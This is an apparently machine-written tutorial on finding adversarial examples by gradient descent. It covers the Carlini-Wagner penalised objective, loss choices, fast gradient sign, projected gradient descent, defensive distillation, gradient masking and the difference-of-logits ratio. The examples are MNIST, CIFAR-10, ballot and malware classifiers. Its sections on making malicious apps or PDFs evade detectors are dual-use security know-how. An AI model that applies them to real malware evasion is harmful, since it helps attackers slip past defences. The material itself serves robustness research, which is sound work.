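# Finding adversarial examples by gradient descent on a weighted sum of distortion and adversarial loss

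## Adversarial examples and how the search for them is posed

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a classifier mislabels it, but that stays close to the original or keeps its function. The best-known cases are photographs with changes too faint for a person to notice. In computer security, the input may be a malicious file altered so that a detector labels it harmless. The US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies such attacks as evasion, in which the attacker changes the input to a trained model but not its training data.

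Researchers mostly find adversarial examples by optimisation. One of the oldest methods minimises the sum of two terms, the size of the change to the input and a weighted loss that falls as the classifier gets closer to the wrong answer. In *AttackBench*, a benchmark of about a hundred attack implementations, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) explain that these terms conflict, because reducing the loss makes the errors more confident but the changes larger.

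### Classifiers, logits and gradients

A neural network classifier maps a vector of numbers, $x$, to one of several labels. It first computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and then applies softmax, which turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one and serve as probabilities. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write $Z(x)_i$ for the logit of class $i$ and $C(x)$ for the label, which is the class with the highest probability. Softmax preserves the order of the logits, so the label is also the class with the highest logit.

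MNIST is a standard collection of small grey images of handwritten digits, each 28 × 28 pixels. Dividing each grey level by 255 turns an image into a vector of 784 numbers between 0 and 1. Given this vector, a network returns ten logits, one per digit.

A malware detector works on a different kind of vector. Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification*, represent an Android app as a vector of zeros and ones, where each entry records whether the app has some property, such as a particular system call or access to the internet. Their network has two outputs, benign and malicious. They trained it on Drebin, a research dataset that contains 129,013 apps and 545,333 features, according to *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions* (2018). The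 average app has 48 of those features, so its vector is almost entirely zeros. An attacker can only change an entry from zero to one or from one to zero, which is a problem for methods that rely on small steps. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, also distinguish the feature space, which contains the vectors the detector works on, from the problem space, which contains the actual applications.

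Training a network means adjusting its parameters to reduce a loss on fixed data. The search for an adversarial example instead holds the parameters fixed and differentiates the loss with respect to the input. The gradient has one entry per pixel or feature, giving the rate at which the loss changes with that coordinate, and one backward pass computes every entry. The gradient of a linear score $w \cdot x + b$ is $w$ at every point, but a neural network's gradient varies with the input, so the search has to recompute it after every step.

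This search assumes access to the model's parameters, which is called the white-box setting. NIST explains that studying such a well-informed attacker tests a system, and any mitigation, against the worst case. Carlini and Wagner add that keeping the parameters secret gives only limited protection, since an attacker can train a substitute model, find adversarial examples for it, and use them against the original.

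### Which error, and how large a change

A targeted search aims at one chosen wrong label, $t$, while an untargeted search accepts any label other than the correct one, $y$. Carlini and Wagner consider the untargeted search weaker, because one can always run a targeted search for every wrong class and keep the closest result, which takes longer but is often more accurate. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) combines the two, using the target only to steer the search and accepting any wrong label it finds. A malware detector with two labels has only one wrong label for each input, so the two searches are the same. Grosse and colleagues consider only the change from malicious to benign, reasoning that an honest developer has no interest in making a harmless app look like malware.

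The change itself is the perturbation, $\delta$, so the altered input is $x + \delta$. Its size under a chosen distance is the distortion, and most of the literature measures distortion with one of four norms. Here they are for a toy perturbation of four pixels, $\delta = (0.3,\ 0,\ -0.4,\ 0)$:

| Norm | What it measures | Value for this $\delta$ |
|---|---|---|
| $L_0$ | number of coordinates that change | 2 |
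| $L_1$ | sum of the absolute changes | 0.7 |
| $L_2$ | square root of the sum of squared changes | 0.5 |
| $L_\infty$ | largest single change | 0.4 |

Spreading the same total over seven pixels, 0.1 each, leaves the $L_1$ norm at 0.7 but raises $L_0$ to 7 and lowers $L_2$ to about 0.26 and $L_\infty$ to 0.1. Which perturbation is smaller therefore depends on the norm, and Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that no norm is a perfect measure of what people perceive as similar. On binary vectors, the $L_0$ norm equals the Hamming distance, the number of entries that differ, which Jafari and Shameli-Sendi use for malware.

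Whatever the norm, $x + \delta$ must also be a valid input. For an image on the scale above, every coordinate of $x + \delta$ must stay between 0 and 1, which is called the box constraint.

### Two ways to state the problem

A fixed-budget attack sets the largest permissible distortion, $\varepsilon$, in advance and looks for the most damaging perturbation within it:

$$\min_{\delta}\ L(x+\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon, \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^d.$$

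Here $L$ is an adversarial loss, a differentiable quantity that falls as the input nears or passes the desired misclassification. A minimum-norm attack exchanges the objective and the constraint:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(x+\delta) \ne y, \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^d.$$

A targeted version has $C(x+\delta) = t$ in place of the inequality.

Cinà and colleagues call the minimum-norm problem the more complex one, because a solver must find an adversarial example and also make its perturbation as small as possible. The shape of the constraints adds to the difficulty. In the fixed-budget problem, the perturbation has to stay inside a ball around the original input. The starting point $\delta = 0$ is already inside, and if a step leaves the ball, the solver can move back to the nearest permissible point, which is called projection. In the minimum-norm problem,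 the permissible region is the set of all inputs that the network gets wrong. Its boundary is as complicated as the network, and the original input normally lies outside it. No simple formula gives the point in the region nearest to the original input, which is the point the solver is trying to find.

The extra work of a minimum-norm attack gives a distance $d(x)$ for each input from a single run. The attack success rate at any budget $\varepsilon$ is then the share of inputs with $d(x) \le \varepsilon$. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) gives this as the reason to prefer minimum-norm attacks for measuring robustness. A fixed-budget attack has to run again for each new $\varepsilon$, and results at a single $\varepsilon$ can be misleading. When Scionis and colleagues moved away from the customary budget on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs,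 17 defences shifted by at least five places in the $L_2$ ranking. They also point out that the distance a solver returns is only an upper bound on the minimum, since a closer adversarial example may exist.

A fixed-budget attack can also give a minimum-norm answer, but this takes more computation because the attack must be run repeatedly with different budgets. To compare the two families, Cinà and colleagues ran each fixed-budget attack at a starting budget $\varepsilon$, doubled it after a failure or halved it after a success, and then narrowed the range by binary search, using ten rounds in all.

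### From a changed label to a weighted loss

Gradient descent cannot use the condition $C(x+\delta) \ne y$ directly, because the label is a step function of the input. Suppose the two largest logits for a digit are 9.0 for "3" and 4.0 for "7", and brightening one pixel changes them to 8.9 and 4.2. The gap has narrowed, but the label is still "3". The derivative of the label is zero almost everywhere and does not exist at the boundary, where the label jumps, so it gives the solver no direction to follow.

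The logits do register the progress, so the remedy is to put a function of them in the label's place. Carlini and Wagner look for a function $f$ such that $f(x+\delta) \le 0$ exactly when $C(x+\delta) = t$. One candidate is the largest logit among the other classes minus the target's logit, cut off at zero. With "7" as the target, brightening the pixel lowers this $f$ from 5.0 to 4.7. (There are other candidates, and the choice among them affects the results a good deal.) The condition $f \le 0$ is still an awkward constraint, so Carlini and Wagner move it into the objective:

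$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_p + c \cdot f(x+\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^d.$$

This is the penalised objective. The weight $c > 0$ sets the trade-off between distortion and adversarial loss. The only remaining constraint is the box constraint, which is easy to satisfy.

A classifier with two input pixels shows how the choice of weight affects the result. Suppose the gap between the correct logit and the target logit is $3x_1 + 4x_2 - 1.3$, and the search starts from $x = (0.9,\ 0.9)$, where the gap is 5. The smallest $L_2$ perturbation that closes the gap is $\delta = (-0.6,\ -0.8)$, which has length 1 and points directly against the gradient $(3, 4)$. The weighted-sum method instead minimises $\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max(\text{gap}, 0)$, where the $L_2$ norm is commonly squared to simplify the derivative. With $c = 0.2$, the minimum is at $\delta = (-0.3,\ -0.4)$,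 halfway to the boundary, so the label does not change. With $c = 0.4$, the minimum reaches the smallest perturbation that closes the gap, $(-0.6,\ -0.8)$. It stays there for any larger $c$, because the adversarial loss is flat beyond the boundary and moving further only increases the distortion.

Carlini and Wagner state that, for some weight $c$, the best solution of the penalised objective matches the best solution of the constrained problem. On a real network, however, gradient descent may settle in a local minimum that is much worse than this solution. Which minimum it reaches can depend on $c$, so finding a good weight requires a separate search.

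### The two papers of 2013

Gradient-based searches appeared in two places in 2013, once for each of the constrained problems.

In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first published in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues studied the fixed-budget problem in the context of security. Their main test case was a detector of malicious PDF files. Their method applied to any classifier with a differentiable score $g(x)$, positive for malicious inputs and negative for legitimate ones, whereas earlier work on evasion had covered only linear and a few other simple classifiers. They minimised $g$ within a maximum distance of the original by stepping against the gradient and projecting back whenever a step went beyond that distance. They continued past the decision boundary because a defender could undo a bare crossing by adjusting the threshold slightly.

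The PDF detector worked on counts of about 100 keywords. Removing objects from a PDF tends to corrupt it, so Biggio and colleagues only allowed the counts to increase. With 5 to 10 additions, they almost always evaded a linear classifier. Neural networks were harder to evade because the score was nearly flat around many of the malicious samples, so the gradient was close to zero and the search stalled. To fix this, they added a second, weighted term that favoured regions dense with legitimate samples. This objective was already a weighted sum, but its second term measured resemblance to legitimate files, not distance from the original.

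Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, posed the minimum-norm problem for image classifiers. They judged an exact solution too hard in general and minimised

$$c\,|r| + \text{loss}_f(x+r,\ l) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x+r \in [0,1]^m,$$

where $r$ is the perturbation and $l$ the target label. Their solver was L-BFGS, a method that estimates the curvature of a function from its recent gradients. They noted that the penalty would give the exact answer for a convex loss and gives only an approximation for a neural network. The approximation was good enough. For every image they tried, on three kinds of network, they found an adversarial example that was hard to tell from the original, and one set of altered photographs all came out of the classifier AlexNet as "ostrich". Random noise does nothing comparable. On MNIST digits, noise with a standard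 deviation of 1 still left accuracy at 51%, whereas adversarial perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 brought it to zero.

In this formula $c$ multiplies the distance, so a larger $c$ means a smaller change. Carlini and Wagner instead multiply the adversarial loss by $c$, so a larger value favours misclassification. Dividing the 2013 objective by $c$ gives the loss a weight of $1/c$, so the two objectives differ only in scale. The placement of $c$ matters when reading the original paper, in which Szegedy and colleagues describe a line search for the minimum $c$ that succeeds. With $c$ on the distance, one would expect the closest adversarial example at the largest $c$ that succeeds. The smallest successful $c$ is the natural goal when $c$ multiplies the loss. From here on, $c$ always multiplies the adversarial loss.

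### Fast gradient sign and projected gradient descent

Fixed-budget attacks need no weight, because $\varepsilon$ settles the trade-off in advance. They can also be very cheap. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a single step for the $L_\infty$ budget, the fast gradient sign method:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

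$J$ is the training loss for model parameters $\theta$ and correct label $y$, and the step increases it. The formula comes from treating $J$ as linear near $x$. If each coordinate may move by at most $\varepsilon$, a linear function grows most when every coordinate moves the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction given by the sign of its partial derivative. For a linear score with $n$ weights of average magnitude $m$, the total shift is $\varepsilon m n$, which grows with the number of pixels although no pixel changes by more than $\varepsilon$. On GoogLeNet, a large image classifier, $\varepsilon = 0.007$, the smallest change an 8-bit image can record, was enough to change the label of a photograph.

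For a linear model the method is exact. Goodfellow and colleagues applied it with $\varepsilon = 0.25$ to a logistic regression that classified digits as 3s or 7s, and the error rose from 1.6% to 99%. On the two-pixel classifier above, the step lowers both pixels equally and closes the gap at $\varepsilon = 5/7$, or about 0.71. This perturbation is smaller than the $L_2$ solution in the $L_\infty$ norm (0.71 against 0.8) but slightly larger in the $L_2$ norm (1.01 against 1). A targeted version subtracts the signed gradient of the loss for the target label. Carlini and Wagner stress that the method is designed to be fast, not to find the smallest perturbation.

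A network is only roughly linear, and only near $x$, so many small steps usually do better than one large one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made projected gradient descent the standard form:

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^{k} + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{k}, y)\big)\Big).$$

In their notation, $L$ is the training loss, so the search ascends $L$, or equivalently descends $-L$. $S$ is the set of allowed perturbations, $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the projection. Under an $L_\infty$ budget, the projection just clips each coordinate to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value, and then to the box. Biggio and colleagues had earlier used essentially the same loop of step and projection on PDF files.

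Since the loss is not concave, gradient ascent is not guaranteed to reach the global maximum. To test how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 under the $L_\infty$ norm, restarting the ascent from 100,000 random points in the ball around each of five images. The end points lay far apart, but the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They conjectured that no method using only gradients would find much better maxima, but acknowledged that isolated, much higher maxima might exist where gradient methods rarely land.

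## How the adversarial loss measures nearness to misclassification

Many functions of the logits can serve as $f$ in the penalised objective. They indicate roughly the same decision boundary but differ in how steeply they fall as the input approaches it, and gradient descent uses only this slope. The choice of $f$ determined whether a defence called defensive distillation appeared to work.

### Cross-entropy, probabilities and the logit margin

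Most classifiers learn by minimising cross-entropy, and early searches for adversarial examples reused it. For a target label $t$, it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to $t$:

$$-\log p_t = -z_t + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}, \qquad p_t = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}},$$

where $z_j$ is short for the logit $Z(x+\delta)_j$. Cross-entropy falls as the target becomes more probable and approaches zero as $p_t$ approaches 1. It has no special value at the decision boundary.

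Another option is to use the probability directly, for instance $\max(0.5 - p_t,\ 0)$, which reaches zero once the target has half of the total probability. The logit margin leaves softmax out altogether:

$$f(x+\delta) = \max\Big(\max_{i \ne t} z_i - z_t,\ -\kappa\Big).$$

This is the logit gap from the previous section, with a floor of $-\kappa$ instead of zero, where the constant $\kappa \ge 0$ is the confidence margin. The loss stops falling at the boundary when $\kappa = 0$, but when $\kappa = 5$ it keeps falling until the target's logit exceeds every other logit by 5.

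The table gives these losses at four points of an imaginary search with three classes. The logits are listed in the order correct class, target class, third class.

| Logits | $p_t$ | Cross-entropy | $\max(0.5 - p_t, 0)$ | Margin, $\kappa = 0$ | Margin, $\kappa = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 2, 1) | 0.047 | 3.07 | 0.45 | 3 | 3 |
| (4, 3, 1) | 0.259 | 1.35 | 0.24 | 1 | 1 |
| (3, 4, 1) | 0.705 | 0.35 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
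| (1, 7, 0) | 0.997 | 0.003 | 0 | 0 | −5 |

The label changes between the second row and the third. After that, cross-entropy keeps falling, but the margin with $\kappa = 0$ is flat, so with the margin only the distortion term still affects the search.

An untargeted search uses the correct label $y$ instead. It can minimise $z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i$, or it can maximise the cross-entropy of $y$, as projected gradient descent usually does. The sign of the logit difference shows whether a point is misclassified, but the size of the cross-entropy does not. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives a counterexample, shown here with ten classes. At one point, the correct class has probability 0.11, one other class has 0.09 and the remaining eight have 0.10 each. The predicted label is still correct, and the cross-entropy is 2.21. At a second point, the correct class has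 probability 0.49 and one other class has 0.51. This point is an adversarial example, but its cross-entropy is only 0.71. A search that maximises cross-entropy therefore selects the first point over the adversarial example.

The logit difference avoids this problem for a single input, but it is still unreliable for comparing models. Suppose model A classifies 100 inputs correctly, each by a logit gap of 0.01, and model B gets 99 of them wrong by 0.01 and one right by 100. The average gap in favour of the correct class is 0.01 for A and about 0.99 for B, although B is nearly always wrong. Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) prove in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* that such reversals can also occur when an attacker can move the inputs, for both cross-entropy and margin-based losses. Only losses that count errors, up to a scale factor and a constant for each label, always rank models by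 their errors. The adversarial loss should therefore guide the search, but the evaluation should count the labels that changed.

### Seven losses on the same digits

Carlini and Wagner compared seven candidates for $f$ on 1,000 random MNIST instances. For each one they tried 20 values of the weight $c$, chosen by binary search, and ran 10,000 steps of gradient descent at each value. The figures below are for randomly chosen targets and use a change of variables, one of three methods they tried, to keep the pixels in range.

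| Loss | Built from | Mean $L_2$ distortion | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | cross-entropy of the target | 4.35 | 100% |
| $f_2$ | gap between probabilities, cut off at zero | 3.22 | 44% |
| $f_3$ | smoothed gap between probabilities | 3.47 | 44% |
| $f_4$ | 0.5 minus the target's probability, cut off at zero | 4.03 | 55% |
| $f_5$ | logarithm involving the target's probability | 3.58 | 100% |
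| $f_6$ | gap between logits, cut off at zero | 3.47 | 100% |
| $f_7$ | smoothed gap between logits | 3.53 | 100% |

The mean distortions include only successful attacks, so the 3.22 for $f_2$ leaves out more than half of the inputs, probably the harder ones. Only the comparison between rows is informative. In the same paper, the finished $L_2$ search has an average distortion of 1.76 on MNIST, about half the lowest mean in this table.

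Among the losses that always succeeded, the logit margin, $f_6$, did best and cross-entropy did worst. With the hardest target for each input, the mean distortion was 6.03 for the margin and 7.76 for cross-entropy, while the success rates of $f_2$, $f_3$ and $f_4$ dropped to between 17% and 24%. A user who needs an adversarial example for every input would therefore be worse off with any of those three than with cross-entropy, although Carlini and Wagner call cross-entropy the worst performer of the seven.

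The paper misprints two of these formulas. The definition requires $f \le 0$ exactly when the network outputs the target label, and Carlini and Wagner repeat this condition in their slides. The printed $f_1$ is $-\text{loss} + 1$, where the loss is the cross-entropy of the target. This is negative when the target is improbable, so minimising it would drive the search away from the target. The printed $f_5$ is $-\log(2p_t - 2)$, which is undefined because $p_t$ is at most 1 and the argument of the logarithm is therefore never positive. The correctly printed $f_4$ meets the condition in only one direction, because with three or more classes the target can be the most probable label with a probability below one half.

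### Why no fixed weight suits a probability

To explain the failures, Carlini and Wagner drew a straight line from each original image to its adversarial example, using 1,000 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The target's logit grew almost linearly along the line (the correlation was above 0.9). The target's probability therefore followed an S-shaped logistic curve, which is nearly flat at the start and steep near the boundary.

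With two classes and a logit gap $m$, the target's probability is $p_t = 1/(1+e^m)$, and its slope with respect to $m$ has magnitude $p_t(1-p_t)$. This magnitude is $1/4$ at the boundary, where $m = 0$, and about $8 \times 10^{-7}$, or roughly $2^{-20}$, at a gap of 14.

Now add the distortion term. A small step away from the original image pays off only if the weighted fall in $f$ exceeds the rise in distortion, which requires

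$$c > \frac{1}{|\nabla f(x)|}.$$

With a slope of $2^{-20}$, $c$ must be about a million before the search moves. Once it does, the slope grows exponentially, and the same $c$ makes the adversarial loss far outweigh the distortion. The search then follows whatever direction lowers $f$ fastest, regardless of how far it has gone. A smaller $c$ would suit the last part of the path, but the search would never leave the starting point. When Carlini and Wagner tried constants from $10^{-10}$ to $10^{10}$, the average for $f_4$ was $10^6$, as expected from this argument. The slope of the logit margin stays roughly constant along the path, so one weight can serve throughout.

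They apply the same explanation to cross-entropy, where it is less convincing. They report an average gradient of $2^{-20}$ for $f_1$ near the original image and $2^{-1}$ at the closest adversarial example. But the derivative of $-\log p_t$ with respect to the target's logit is $p_t - 1$, which is close to −1 at the start, when $p_t$ is small. The untargeted form has a derivative that starts near zero, with magnitude $1 - p_y$. The good result for $f_7$ also weakens the explanation. This function is $\log(1 + e^m) - \log 2$, where $m$ is the gap between the best other logit and the target's. With two classes, it is exactly the target's cross-entropy minus a constant. With three classes the two are still close. In the first row of the example above, $\log(1+e^m)$ is 3.05 and cross-entropy is 3.07. The shapes of two such similar functions should not make their distortions differ by a fifth.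 The difference may have come from the logits of the remaining classes or from the way the software computed the loss.

### Defensive distillation

In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) proposed a defence that needed only a second round of training. It divides the logits by a constant $T$, the temperature, before softmax. A high temperature makes the probabilities more even. The defender trains a first network at temperature $T$, records the class probabilities it outputs for each training image, and trains a second network of the same design on those probabilities, also at temperature $T$. After training, the second network runs at temperature 1.

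The test of distillation used 100 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, with all nine wrong labels as targets for each image. The search used gradients to pick the most influential features, changed them by a large fixed amount, and stopped if it had not succeeded after changing 112. On MNIST, it succeeded for 95.89% of the targets against an ordinary network and 0.45% against one distilled at $T = 100$. On CIFAR-10, the rate fell from 87.89% to 5.11%. Distillation lowered accuracy by at most 1.37 percentage points.

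Papernot and colleagues thought the distilled network resisted attack because it was smooth. They reasoned that if the gradients are small, a small perturbation cannot change the output much. Their measurements seemed to support this. Of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, 7,908 had an average gradient below $10^{-40}$ on the distilled network, compared with 8 on the ordinary one.

Carlini and Wagner had a different explanation. Training divides the distilled network's logits by 100 before softmax, so the network learns to make them about 100 times larger. They found that the absolute values of the logits summed to 5.8 on average for the ordinary network and 482 for the distilled one. At test time the logits are no longer divided, so softmax puts almost all the probability on one class.

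In the three-class example, multiplying the logits (5, 2, 1) by 100 gives (500, 200, 100). The label stays the same, but the target's probability is now $e^{-300}$, or about $10^{-130}$. Numbers in 32-bit arithmetic, which Papernot and colleagues used, lose precision below about $10^{-38}$ and become zero below about $10^{-45}$. The computer therefore stores both the probability and its gradient as zero, so the search never moves from its starting point. The logit margin at the same point is 300, and its gradient has the same direction as before.

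If this explanation is right, a change to the loss should be enough to defeat the defence, and Carlini and Wagner confirmed it in several ways:

- The L-BFGS search of Szegedy and colleagues failed on distilled networks with cross-entropy. It stopped failing when they replaced cross-entropy with the logit-based loss and kept the solver.
- In Carlini and Wagner (2016), *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, they kept the feature-picking search but divided the logits by $T$ before softmax, with two smaller changes. It reached 96.4% of its targets on MNIST and changed 36.4 pixels on average. On an ordinary network the same search reached 86% and changed 45 pixels, though they had tuned it for the distilled one.
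- Their own searches with the logit margin succeeded on every input, under the $L_0$, $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ norms.
- When they varied the temperature from 1 to 100 on MNIST, its correlation with the average distance to an adversarial example was −0.05.

Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation adds almost no robustness. Their MNIST results support this better than their CIFAR-10 results. With distillation, the average $L_2$ distance to an adversarial example rose from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. A distance of 0.60 is still small, however, and far from the near-immunity that the first test suggested. Papernot and McDaniel acknowledged in *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) that attackers could evade the defence, and proposed a variant.

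An attack can work from the logits and still fail. The feature-picking search in its original form used the logits, but it failed on distilled networks because it gave equal importance to changes in every logit. If a pixel raised the target's logit by 10 and that of a class with no chance of winning by 15, the search rejected the pixel. Larger logits made the problem worse. The margin loss avoids it by counting only the target's strongest rival. Dividing the logits by $T$ did not fix the fast gradient sign method, and Carlini and Wagner say they do not know why.

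Researchers call this kind of failure gradient masking. Adversarial examples exist nearby, but the gradients do not lead to them. Several later defences also masked gradients, by other means. It can happen even without a defence. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) found gradient masking in classifiers that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. The task is so easy that ordinary training produces extreme logits. For one image, the logits were 49.2 and −48.6, so the smaller probability and the gradient both rounded to zero. For a similar image with logits of 18.5 and −18.1, the gradient remained nonzero.

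The effect on their robustness figures was large. They attacked a ResNet-20, a common image network, with a budget of 255/255, which lets the search replace the whole image. With cross-entropy, the network still appeared to classify 64% of the images correctly. With the plain logit difference, the figure was 0% at both this budget and 4/255, the smallest they tried. *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026) also reports that extensive tuning of a cross-entropy search against a vision transformer did not bring accuracy to zero, even at the full budget.

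### What the confidence margin does

With $\kappa = 0$, going past the boundary does not lower the adversarial loss, so this setting is right for measuring the smallest perturbation. A larger $\kappa$ produces a more decisive error but requires a larger change. In the two-pixel classifier of the previous section, setting $\kappa = 0.5$ lengthens the perturbation from 1 to 1.1 and requires raising the weight $c$ from 0.4 to 0.44.

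A logit lead of $\kappa$ makes the target $e^\kappa$ times as probable as its nearest rival. That is about 150 times for $\kappa = 5$ and 490 million times for $\kappa = 20$. A larger lead helps the attacker only on a different network, whose decision boundary lies elsewhere, because the label has already changed on the network used for the search.

Carlini and Wagner checked this with two MNIST networks, each trained on half of the training data. They found adversarial examples for the first network, with $\kappa$ between 0 and 40, and tested them on the second. The share that also fooled the second network rose roughly linearly with $\kappa$ and levelled off near 100% at about $\kappa = 20$. When the second network was distilled, the share reached 100% only at $\kappa = 40$.

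This breaks distillation a second time, without any gradient from the defended network. Carlini and Wagner recommend the test for any new defence because it works even when a defence blocks gradients completely. Fooling the distilled network required extra confidence, which suggests that its boundary differs somewhat more from an ordinary network's, but a large enough $\kappa$ overcame the difference.

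Whether a given $\kappa$ is large depends on the size of the network's logits. A lead of 20 is large for a network with logits of about 5, but small for a distilled network with logits in the hundreds.

### Removing the dependence on scale

Multiplying all logits by a positive constant changes no label, so it doesn't affect a network's robustness, but it can change the result of a search for adversarial examples. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, took a defended CIFAR-10 model on which nearly every entry of the cross-entropy gradient was zero. They divided its logits by 10, 100 and 1,000 and ran the same projected gradient descent each time. The rescaling alone restored the gradients and gave a much lower and more accurate estimate of robustness. *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and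 Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2022) also shows that measured accuracy changes visibly as the scale of the logits varies from $10^{-3}$ to $10^3$.

The logit margin is much less sensitive, but it does grow with the logits. In the penalised objective with $\kappa = 0$, a search over $c$ can absorb this, since logits 100 times larger have the same effect as a weight 100 times larger. Still, Croce and Hein point out that an extreme scale could in principle mask the gradients of the margin too. They propose dividing the margin by another difference of logits, so that the scale cancels. This is the difference-of-logits ratio, or DLR. In the form that falls towards misclassification, it is

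$$\text{DLR}^+ = \frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}},$$

where $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. (Croce and Hein maximise the negative of this. The version here is from Rony, Granger and colleagues (2020), *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks*, who use it as the constraint in a minimum-norm attack.) For the logits (5, 2, 1), the ratio is $3/4$, and for (500, 200, 100) it is still $3/4$. It lies between 0 and 1 while the label is correct and turns negative when the label changes.

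The denominator also affects the direction of the search. The logits (5, 4, 1) and (5, 4, 4) have the same margin of 1, but the ratio is 0.25 for the first and 1 for the second. The loss therefore favours points where one other class has a logit close to the correct class's and the third-largest logit is much lower. For a targeted search, the numerator becomes $z_y - z_t$ and the denominator $z_{\pi_1} - (z_{\pi_3} + z_{\pi_4})/2$. Without the new denominator, whenever the label was still correct and the target ranked third, the numerator and denominator would be identical and the loss would be stuck at 1.

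Croce and Hein compared the losses on 43 models trained to resist $L_\infty$ perturbations, using a version of projected gradient descent that sets its own step size. After the search, the models' accuracy averaged 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the margin loss and 48.53% with DLR, where lower accuracy means a stronger search. Across all their versions of projected gradient descent, the margin loss was up to 21% worse than DLR on a single model and never more than 5% better. The two are therefore close on average, but DLR's largest shortfall is smaller. On models trained for the $L_2$ norm, the choice of loss made little difference.

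Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, instead fix cross-entropy. They divide the logits by the gap between the top two, treating the gap as a constant when differentiating, and multiply by a factor that they recompute at each step to keep the rounding error small. With a factor of 1, both (5, 2, 1) and (500, 200, 100) become about (1.67, 0.67, 0.33), and no probability is near zero. They argue that the margin and DLR losses lose useful information by ignoring most of the logits. The table gives the accuracy of four of their models after 100 attack steps.

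| Model | Cross-entropy | Logit margin | DLR | Rescaled cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural level sets (CIFAR-10) | 79.12% | 40.07% | 45.10% | 40.12% |
| "Uncovering limits", larger network (CIFAR-10) | 67.96% | 66.70% | 66.78% | 65.95% |
| Adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues (MNIST) | 93.06% | 93.19% | 93.63% | 93.07% |
| Robustness library (ImageNet) | 32.16% | 32.24% | 32.80% | 30.08% |

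On the first model, plain cross-entropy overstates robustness by almost 40 percentage points, and DLR does worse than the simple margin. On the MNIST and ImageNet models, plain cross-entropy is slightly stronger than both DLR and the margin. Rescaled cross-entropy is the best or within 0.05 points of the best in all four rows, which suggests that much of cross-entropy's poor performance in fixed-budget attacks comes from arithmetic and little from the shape of the loss.

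DLR needs at least three classes because its denominator uses a third logit. Mahmood and colleagues dropped the denominator for their two-class ballot classifiers and used the plain logit difference, which worked on all of their models. For a malware detector with two outputs, benign and malicious, the natural choice is likewise the malicious logit minus the benign one.

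## Choosing the weight on the adversarial loss

Once the loss is chosen, the penalised objective still has one free parameter, the weight $c$. If $c$ is too small, the label doesn't change, and if it is too large, the adversarial example tends to be farther from the original than necessary. The right value differs between inputs, so most implementations repeat the whole search for a perturbation many times with different values of $c$. The effect of $c$ is easiest to see for a linear classifier, where the minimiser has an exact formula.

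### A linear classifier in full

Take the score $s(x) = 3x_1 + 4x_2 - 1.5$, with the correct label for positive scores and the wrong label at zero or below. The input $(0.5,\ 0.5)$ has a score of 2. The penalised objective, with squared $L_2$ distortion and the positive part of the score as its loss, is

$$\min_{\delta}\ \delta_1^2 + \delta_2^2 + c \cdot \max(2 + 3\delta_1 + 4\delta_2,\ 0).$$

While the score is positive, the gradient of this objective is $2\delta + c\,(3, 4)$. It vanishes at $\delta = -\tfrac{c}{2}(3, 4)$, where the score has fallen to $2 - \tfrac{25}{2}c$ (the 25 is $3^2 + 4^2$). This reaches zero at

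$$c^* = \frac{2 \cdot 2}{25} = 0.16.$$

At $c = 0.1$, the minimiser is $(-0.15,\ -0.20)$ and the score there is still 0.75, so the search fails. The optimiser has minimised the objective correctly, since the objective is 0.1375 at that point and 0.16 at the nearest point of the boundary. With this weight, moving from the minimiser to the boundary increases the distortion term by more than it reduces the weighted adversarial loss.

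For any $c$ above 0.16, the minimiser stays on the boundary, as in the earlier two-pixel example, because the adversarial loss is flat beyond it. Both $c = 0.17$ and $c = 1000$ give $\delta = (-0.24,\ -0.32)$, which has length 0.4 and produces the input $(0.26,\ 0.18)$.

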